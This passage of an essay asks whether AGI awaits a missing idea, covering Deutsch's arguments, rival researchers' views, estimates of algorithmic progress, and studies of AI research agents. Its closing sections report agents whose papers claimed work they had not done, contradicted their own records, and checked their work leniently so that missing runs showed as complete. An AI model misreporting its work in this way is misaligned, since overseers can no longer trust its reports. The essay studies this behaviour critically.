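This is the weakest step in the essay. Geneticists who compared the human and chimpanzee genomes in 2005 counted about 35 million single-letter differences, or roughly 9 megabytes of information. Most probably do nothing, but the total leaves room for far more than one idea. A LessWrong contributor finds a deeper problem. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the fourth may be small, but a programmer who discovered it would still have to work out the other three.

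If AGI depends on one idea, nobody can say when it will arrive, because nobody can predict the content of a future discovery. On the podcast *Strange Loop*, Deutsch said he wished there were enough theoretical progress for him to estimate whether the rest would be fast or slow. Yet he told the Spectator, in *David Deutsch* (2025), that AI researchers are "nowhere near" achieving AGI. He can say that nobody has published the idea, but by his own reasoning he can't know that AGI is far off, because somebody might have the idea next week.

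### How to recognise an AGI

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), an essay in *Possible Minds*, Deutsch argues that AI and AGI are nearly opposites. Engineers usually improve an AI by giving it a fixed goal and narrowing what it considers. A chess engine, for example, gets better by concentrating on the moves most likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, choose the most interesting move over the best one, or invent a new game. Old introductions to computing called the computer a "Totally Obedient Moron", and Deutsch wants a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

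He said on *Strange Loop* that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, and that they are going in "a great direction", but not towards AGI.

Deutsch also concludes that no test of outputs can guide researchers to AGI, because an AGI has no fixed standard of success. Someone who sets out to solve a physics problem may end up with a solution, a proof that none exists, or an interest in a different problem. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a program from a person through conversation. Deutsch sees no reason to think that a program that fools the judge for longer is any closer to being a person.

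Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. Deutsch believes that for hundreds of thousands of years early humans could create explanations but invented almost nothing, because they used this creativity to copy each other's customs and suppressed anyone who tried to improve those customs. An observer who judged them by their inventions would have missed that they were universal explainers.

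Even so, Deutsch writes that "we'll know an AGI when we see one", and in September 2025 he accepted an example. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was on stage at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. Telecom Live's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* describes how the host asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

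According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch thinks we know people are general intelligences by their story, including how they chose which problems mattered to them. Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it had done so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

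His agreement is consistent with his view of tests. Nobody can write down the correct theory of quantum gravity in advance, but physicists could criticise a proposed theory. The story would be harder to check, because a language model can write a plausible account of motives it never had. Someone would have to compare the account with records of what the system tried.

Kevin Okemwa, who reported on the exchange for Windows Central, objects that such a system might still be poor at many other subjects. This is fair if AGI means being able to do the full range of human intellectual work. It matters less to Deutsch, who thinks anything that can create some explanations can create them all.

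### Researchers who think something else is missing

Deutsch is unusual in asking AI researchers for philosophy. Others want a new idea for technical reasons, and they disagree about what it is.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks AI lacks a *world model* that would let it predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" proposes systems that predict the important features of a scene instead of every detail. Someone who sees a glass tip over knows that the water will spill but can't predict, and doesn't need to predict, the shape of the puddle.

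LeCun often supports this by estimating how much a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, which is comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text alone can't be enough. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, so the number of bytes is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from them.

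Sutskever thinks present models *generalise* badly, meaning that they apply what they have learned to new situations less well than people do. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours. We would expect a better career from a student who did well after only 100 hours. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies could count on better results from more data and larger models. He thinks AI has now returned to an age of research. He said he had ideas about what was missing but would not describe them in detail, and he guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

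Judea Pearl, the subject of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, thinks AI lacks an understanding of cause and effect. A barometer falls before a storm, so a system that learns only from correlations can use one to predict the weather. But the correlations alone don't show that pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. This limits what anyone can infer from passive observation. It is less clear that the limit applies to language models, which learn from text full of causal explanations and reports of experiments, and can now run experiments of their own on a computer.

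Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says AI can't yet form a truly new concept. His "Einstein test" is whether a system with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*). Albergotti's own answer for today's models is "probably not".

Several leading researchers think something is missing, which is some evidence that it is. But they name different things, and a person who has spent years on one approach is likely to think the field needs it.

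### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of *reinforcement learning* (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), made the best-known case for relying on computing power. In "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay, he argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton gives Go, speech recognition and computer vision as similar examples. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can make use of unlimited computing power.

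If Sutton is right, larger computers might make a philosopher's theory of creativity unnecessary, as they have other human insights. But his examples all have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or recognising the right word. Deutsch's argument is about problems where nobody can state the goal in advance, and Sutton's history provides little evidence about those.

The essay doesn't imply that new ideas are unnecessary either, because somebody had to invent the general methods. Sutton wants AI that can discover as people do, rather than AI that contains what people have already discovered, and Deutsch would agree. Sutton also doubts that language models are the way to build it. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to imitate what people have written, when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions.

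Another reply to the missing-idea claim is that AI does need new ideas, but they can be expected to keep arriving as regularly as they have so far. Ray Kurzweil argued in 2001 that computing had kept getting cheaper through five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, because a new one took over whenever the old one reached its limits. AI has also had new paradigms. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models, and in 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before answering. The results of the last fifteen years already include the effects of such ideas, so someone can extrapolate from them without knowing what the next idea will be.

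This is a good argument against anyone who says progress must stop when the current method stops working. It is weaker if AGI needs a much rarer kind of idea, because a once-in-a-century discovery may not show up in fifteen years of data. Trends that survive several changes of technology can also end. For example, travel got faster as people moved from horses to trains to jets, but today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the first Boeing 707s.

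The trend also has to measure progress toward AGI. A summary of a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If so, scores on tests of other abilities could rise indefinitely without indicating when AGI will arrive. But the claim assumes that the ability to create explanations is quite separate from the abilities those tests measure, which Sutton's side disputes.

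### What would count against the claim

The missing-idea claim is easy to protect from refutation. Researchers are always adding ideas, so if a system succeeds, anyone can pick out something new in it and call that the missing piece. A fair test requires people to say beforehand what is missing.

| Who | What is missing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A world model, learned largely from the senses | A system trained mainly on text plans as well as people do in unfamiliar physical situations |
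| Sutskever | The ability to generalise as people do | Larger versions of present models learn new skills from as few examples as people need |
| Pearl | An understanding of cause and effect | Present kinds of model reliably predict the results of new experiments |
| Hassabis | The ability to form new concepts | A present kind of model derives relativity from the evidence Einstein had |
| Deutsch | A theory of how minds create explanations | Engineers build an AGI without having such a theory |

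Hassabis's test is the clearest, but it is hard to carry out. Modern text describes relativity, so researchers would have to train the model only on what people wrote before Einstein published it. There is far less of that text, so a model that failed might have lacked data rather than creativity.

Some specific predictions have failed. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Correct answers don't show that the models can plan in the physical world, but LeCun had picked the example as something text could not teach.

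LeCun has also argued that language models must go wrong in long answers because their errors accumulate. If each word has a chance e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that chance is 37% for 1,000 words but only about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 words. The formula is right, but it assumes that a model can never correct a mistake. GPT-6 Astra's success on the physics problems set by Raju and his colleagues suggests this assumption is wrong.

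Optimists have a poor record too. Deutsch recalls that Turing expected people to speak of thinking machines without fear of contradiction by 2000, and that Arthur C. Clarke expected AGI by 2001. TechRadar reports that executives have said recent models are already AGI, but such claims depend heavily on how AGI is defined.

Deutsch never gave a date, so he hasn't missed one, but his 2019 account of AI has aged badly. He wrote that all progress in AI had come from narrowing a program's range of "thoughts", and gave refusing to play chess and inventing a new game as examples of things a mere AI could not even consider. Companies have since made AI more capable by training it on text about almost everything, and an ordinary chatbot can refuse a request or make up the rules of a game. Deutsch could reply that the chatbot doesn't choose to do these things as a person would, but then refusing and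 inventing were not good examples of the difference.

People who share Deutsch's view sometimes state it in a form that is easier to test. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the belief that minds will emerge from larger models to the old belief that maggots arise from meat, and claims that language models only remix their training data. Raju's problems came from unpublished results, so Astra's "remixing" must at least include solving problems that are new to it. Deutsch asks for something harder, which is to choose a problem and find a new theory that solves it.

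Deutsch's idea of *reach* might provide a test that doesn't require a complete AGI. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) connects reach with the range of situations in which a model's predictions stay accurate. One DeepMind system played several Atari games better than people, but failed at Breakout, a game of hitting a ball with a paddle, when the paddle was 3% higher than usual. A player who understood why the ball bounces would hardly have noticed the change. Researchers could change the conditions in ways that a good explanation would cover and check whether a system still performs well. Success would be ambiguous, though, because the system's training might have included similar conditions. The Breakout example is also old, and that system had learned from a narrow set of games, so its failure is little evidence about models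 trained on much broader data.

Deutsch accepts no such partial evidence. Asked on *Strange Loop* what would be a sign of progress towards AGI, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not anything in a machine. His claim can still be tested, because he accepted Altman's example of what would count against it. If engineers made GPT-8 by enlarging and training present models, and it solved quantum gravity for reasons of its own, they would have built an AGI without the theory he calls a prerequisite. But until something like that happens, no result from a machine would change his mind, so he could be wrong for years before anyone could show it.

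General intelligence has already arisen once without a theory, when natural selection produced people who create explanations. Deutsch considers whether programmers could repeat this by letting ape-like AIs evolve in a virtual world. He objects that this would be the most immoral experiment in history because of the suffering it would cause, but he doesn't say that it would fail. If evolution could work without a theory, he needs a further reason to think that training can't. Training also produces programs that nobody designed in detail, and whether it can find one that creates explanations depends on what it rewards and how much computing power it has.

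## What past AI progress has depended on

The recent history of AI gives some idea of how far computing power can replace new ideas. Researchers usually trace progress to three inputs: computing power (or *compute*), data, and algorithms, meaning the design of a model and the procedure for training it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Researchers can't count algorithmic ideas in the same way, so they measure how much compute those ideas save.

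*Algorithmic progress* is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If last year's methods need 300 units of compute to reach some test score and this year's need 100, algorithms have improved threefold. A developer who still uses 300 units now gets a model that would have taken 900 with last year's methods, and researchers call those 900 units the *effective compute*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives yearly growth factors for effective compute of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from bigger budgets and 3 from better algorithms, which multiply to about 11.

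Like total factor productivity, algorithmic progress is whatever improvement the measured inputs leave unexplained, so it includes better data as well as better algorithms.

### Dividing the credit

To divide the credit, researchers fit an equation for how performance depends on training compute, then ask how much less compute a later model needs for the same score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a *scaling law*,

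L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q.

L is the model's error when it predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of text it learns from, and E is the error no model could avoid. The other letters are constants. Raising N or D shrinks the error, but by less each time. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts, and they looked for the amounts that best fit the results.

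They found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is about a threefold gain each year. From 2014 to 2023 the gain was about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. In a separate calculation, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. This broadly fits Wilczek's remark that better chips did at least as much for AI as clever algorithms, although much of the extra compute came from bigger budgets rather than better chips.

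Any single test of language models becomes useless once they all pass it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 38 tests into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They write a model's capability as

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of its methods. The estimate then takes three steps:

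1. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. Meta had released three generations of its LLaMA models, each in several sizes trained in the same way. Across these families k averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute raises a score by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39.
2. With k known, they could calculate b for the best models of each period. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. To raise C by 0.297 through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), which is about 6.

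So the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. The best models improved by 0.55 a year in total, which leaves about 0.25 to be explained by the use of more compute. By the same formula, a gain of 0.25 corresponds to 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fivefold growth in the safety report.

The weak point of this estimate is k, which measures how much compute helps. Its value is 0.20 for LLaMA 2, which implies algorithmic progress of about 4 times a year, but 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which implies about 20 times. A lower k gives a higher figure because, if compute helps less, more of the improvement must have come from something else. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 times a year, and the bottom of that range would mean hardly any algorithmic progress.

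In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated a still higher rate, with the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a widely used index, found the least compute anyone had used to reach each level, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 57.

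This is the rate at which developers catch up with a capability someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the original first, so these savings do little to help anyone reach a new capability.

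In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which later models could easily improve on. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the average fell only to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. It is harder to answer a second complaint, that the yearly gain ranged from 2 times at one capability level to 30,000 times at another, and that some levels had only two or three models. Scher forecast a gain of 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

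Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, guesses that the true rate is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Most studies barely cover *post-training*, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, but this guess includes it. Ho also takes seriously the objection that the 2024 study treated all laboratories as having equally good methods at any one time. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and correcting for this might lower the estimate by up to a factor of nine.

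### Better data and larger scale

If AI methods had become 10 times more efficient each year, those of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, would be about a million times more efficient than those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Ho's observation that the two models don't look very different. Ho suggests that much of the measured gain came from better data and from a few changes that help only at large scale.

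In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues for the importance of data by comparing two models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while the later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, chosen to improve its test scores. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no test includes them. Millidge therefore considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain.

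Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Deutsch, has since tested the idea with a co-author in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The makers of the 2025 text started with much more of the web and trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model. With 10^19 arithmetic operations, the newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains seem to overlap, because together they cut compute by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, rather than the 44 that multiplying them would give.

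Patel and Han do not conclude that work on models was unimportant. Their experiment used small models, and the largest training runs now take more than 10^26 operations, ten million times as many as theirs. Large runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on models has gone into preventing this, so an experiment on small models misses most of the benefit. Small models may also gain more from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to waste on junk. Patel and Han also did not test artificial text, which laboratories now use widely.

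Better data is partly a product of ideas, since somebody had to think of training a program to choose the pages. The experiment counts against the view that AI progress is a series of clever network designs, but not against the importance of ideas in the economists' sense, which includes any recipe others can use.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the effect of scale by removing well-known improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for changes they couldn't test brought the total to less than 100, far short of 22,000.

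They then compared the transformer with the *LSTM*, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated the advantage at 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017 and 352 times for those of 2023. In 2022 researchers corrected the rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text, which also helped mainly at scale and reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted reduced it by a factor of 2.6. Altogether, efficiency improved about 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

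These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the 2023 budgets are about 100,000 times larger than those of the largest LSTM experiments. Other estimates of the transformer's value are much lower. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2 times, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* put it at 10 to 50 times for large models. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of up to about 50.

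If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, the rate of algorithmic progress is a poor way to count ideas. If engineers kept one modern design unchanged and trained it with more compute every year, its measured efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, with no new invention, but would not grow relative to an ordinary transformer. A smooth exponential trend can therefore come from growing budgets and a single idea from 2017, the transformer. If budgets stopped growing, the measured rate would fall, and people could easily mistake that for a shortage of ideas.

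Scale also affects how researchers find ideas. A change that helps only large models looks ordinary in a small experiment, so researchers may discard it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good at small scale but not at large scale. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, Erdil and colleagues warn that a single figure for effective compute hides such differences. They add that efficiency may improve faster for existing AI abilities than for new ones.

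Neither scale-dependent changes nor better data explains all the progress. Models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which scale-dependent changes can't easily explain. Ho thinks better data is a more natural explanation. But some studies that exclude models trained on artificial text or on another model's answers still find very fast progress.

### New ideas or new datasets

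Jack Morris goes further in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, arguing that each big advance came from a new source of data. He lists four:

| Advance | Year | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 2012 | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures |
| Transformer language models | 2017–18 | Text from the whole web |
| Learning from human feedback | 2022 | People's judgements of which answers are good |
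| Reasoning models | 2024 | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris says the methods were much older. The usual way of training a model to predict text comes from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the kind of reinforcement learning behind reasoning models dates from 1992. He expects the next advance to come from another source of data, perhaps video or robot sensors. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* made an earlier version of the argument and suggested that better datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than better algorithms alone.

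Morris thinks that without the transformer, researchers would have trained LSTMs or some other design on web data. The scaling experiments suggest that LSTMs would have been a poor substitute. If the transformer's advantage was 352 times in 2023, an LSTM trained that year would have matched a transformer trained with 1/352 of the compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so LSTMs would have been about four years behind. On the lowest estimate of the advantage, 7.2 times, they would have been less than a year and a half behind.

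Morris's better evidence is that some researchers adjusted a different design, called a state-space model, until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. This suggests that the transformer was replaceable, but the replacement was also an idea, and it took about a year of work and hundreds of changes. Morris infers that there is an upper limit to what any model can learn from a given dataset. There may be, but two designs that perform equally well are weak evidence that both have reached it, because another design might do better. In Patel and Han's experiment, newer recipes did better than older ones on the same text.

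The web also existed for years before the transformer, but developers lacked a method that kept improving as they gave it more text and compute, the kind of method Sutton favours in "The Bitter Lesson". Progress in this case required both the data and the idea.

Reasoning models fit the claim less well. During their training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The checking programs, such as compilers and calculators, are decades old, and nobody collected a new dataset like ImageNet, because the model's attempts provide most of the data. Ho suggests that the method would have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, which would hardly ever have found a right answer to strengthen. So an old idea and an old source of data became useful once compute had produced good enough models.

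Ho and a co-author estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute, though they cost more to run. On the scale Ho and colleagues built in 2025, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Morris is right that these advances used old mathematics, but his standard for a new idea is very strict. Weitzman's inventors also combined things that already existed, and few inventions would pass Morris's test. Morris's history is better evidence that old ideas can become more valuable once there is enough data and compute to use them. That counts against the exhaustion claim, since an idea that people dismissed as useless may become useful later.

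### Whether AI's ideas are getting harder to find

Some improvements in AI can happen only once, such as removing duplicate text from web data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training text (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). We can find out whether later improvements take more effort by comparing the growth of research with the growth of efficiency.

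Tadepalli estimates that AI companies' research inputs grow about 2.4-fold a year, in line with their staff growth, and that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is also about 2.5-fold a year.

By the measure that Bloom and colleagues used for chips and crops, ideas in AI are very quickly getting harder to find. If efficiency improves at a steady percentage while research grows 2.4-fold a year, research productivity halves about every ten months, compared with every ten years for chips. The best models did improve about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but research productivity would have stayed constant only if the rate of progress had grown 2.4-fold every year, and no estimate comes near that.

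Returns to research, r, look less gloomy. In natural logarithms, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research inputs by 0.86, so r is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. That is lower than the 5 for chips but well above the 0.3 for the American economy. An r near 1 means each researcher adds about as much efficiency in absolute terms as before, so the rise in research effort needed comes mostly from measuring progress in percentages.

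The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table uses Tadepalli's figure for research inputs throughout and varies only the yearly gain.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 0.9 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2.1 |
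| Ho's guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× | 2.7 |

The comparison is rough, because the estimates cover different years and companies may not have grown at the same rate throughout. Tadepalli's 95% interval for r, 0.45 to 2.52, is almost as wide as the range of estimates in the table.

None of these figures suggests that ideas have nearly run out. The 2024 study found no clear slowdown after the transformer. When a commenter asked Scher whether researchers might soon run out of insights that reasoning models can use, Scher replied that such rapid progress, if anything, suggests the opposite. I give that reply less weight than the 2024 result, because rapid catching up may show only that copying is easy.

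Whether progress takes more effort, and how much more, is harder to settle. A company's staff includes people who do no research, and researchers also need compute for experiments. If that compute has grown fivefold a year, as training compute has, total research inputs have grown faster than 2.4-fold and r is lower than the table suggests. It is lower still if much of the measured gain came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues think. But the public data miss most of the progress in post-training, where laboratories have recently put much of their effort. Cunningham and colleagues say outsiders would need to know how fast efficiency improves inside the laboratories, how they divide their research spending between people, data and experiments, and how many technical advances already come from AI.

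## Whether AI systems can supply new ideas

To make a discovery, a researcher chooses a problem, proposes an idea for solving it, carries out the work and checks the result. AI systems can be good at one of these stages and poor at another. So far they have done best when people gave them a precisely stated problem and a computer could check the answer.

### Ideas before and after testing

The first large controlled comparison of research ideas from people and machines evaluated the ideas only as proposals. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers who work on AI for language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The model's ideas came from a program that looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas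 on each topic, removed duplicates to leave about 200, and ranked those in a tournament. Reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts', though slightly less feasible.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si's team recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that the team assigned to them at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

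| Measure | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to work better than the experts', scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 out of 10 for effectiveness. Afterwards, the model's lead had disappeared. Its ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' scored 4.78, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

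Even the novelty scores of the model's ideas fell by about a point, although running an experiment can't make an idea less new. Reviewers reading the finished papers may have noticed weaknesses that weren't apparent in the proposals. The program's selection method may also have contributed to the drop, because a tournament between written proposals favours those that read well. The comparison is also biased in the model's favour, because researchers have a good reason to keep an excellent idea for themselves, so the human entries were probably not the best these experts could produce. The models also date from 2024.

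### Choosing a problem

Si's team chose the topics, but Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, left more of the choice to an AI agent, a language model that can use a computer for hours without supervision. The agent wrote at least a dozen candidate questions, discarded those with faults such as an answer that followed from the definitions, and selected one. It then did the study on a laptop and wrote a paper, with no research advice from people. Fujimura reported all five final runs, not just the best. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, a small meeting with a lower bar than a main conference. No human experts confirmed these ratings, so they are weak evidence of quality.

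Fujimura's 13 earlier development runs give more evidence of how the agents chose their questions. In one, the instructions limited storage and computing time, and 7 of the agent's 15 questions concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. The agent seemed to be taking topics from its own working conditions. For the next run, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting research on societal problems, and 14 of the 15 questions were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so these weren't controlled experiments, but they suggest that one sentence written by a person may still determine most of what the machine studies.

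Two runs with nearly the same instructions also produced seven matching pairs of questions, though neither agent had access to the other's work. This resembles the duplication that Si's team found. If many copies of a model produce the same ideas, a thousand copies add far fewer ideas than a thousand independent researchers would, which means a low λ in the idea production function.

Choosing well may matter more as the other stages get easier. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra, a model then unreleased. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier is often just asking the right question. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, proved one of the ten results once people pointed them at it. But knowing that a problem can be solved is a large hint, and anyone who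 points a model at a solved problem already knows this.

### Carrying out open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

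The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented computers, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and close to the ones they had started with themselves. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never restarted with a new approach. In one project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Si's team had also found that the model's ideas looked good until somebody tested them. In the second experiment, the agents could see their ideas failing and still did not find better ones.

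Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using its developer's own software, and saw most of the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some members of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team discloses this and has released most of its records so that others can check its interpretation.

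Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several such experiments in which agents beat people. In one, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and outperformed a limited human baseline. An agent with a fixed score to raise can try many variations and keep the best. It doesn't have to decide what would settle the question, a decision the agents in the NeurIPS experiment got wrong. Laboratory tests can also be used to score attempts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Anthropic reported these figures from tests by two outside laboratories.

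*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made the agents' task easier by giving them an idea as well as a question. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a successful one must meet. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, and none of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. An honesty check was failed by 114 submissions, usually because the agent's paper did not match the code, reported numbers that contradicted the records or claimed work that the agent had not done.

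Some of the false claims came from careless checking. An agent running Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then checked its work against the schedule instead of the plan, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete even though four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient checking of this general kind in 58.

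A score of zero makes the best agents look worse than they were. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions specific to each follow-up. If a paper had 20 such conditions and Astra had an independent 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet them all only about 3% of the time. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientists' success conditions, 4 of Astra's 15 papers passed. Astra also passed the honesty check 11 times, while Opus 4.8, the model that Kirgis and colleagues used, never did. That improvement came within months, but it should be treated with some caution because Astra was also the judge. It would also help to know how many human papers would pass the same test.

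### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits AI systems because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Nobody then has to trust the model, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

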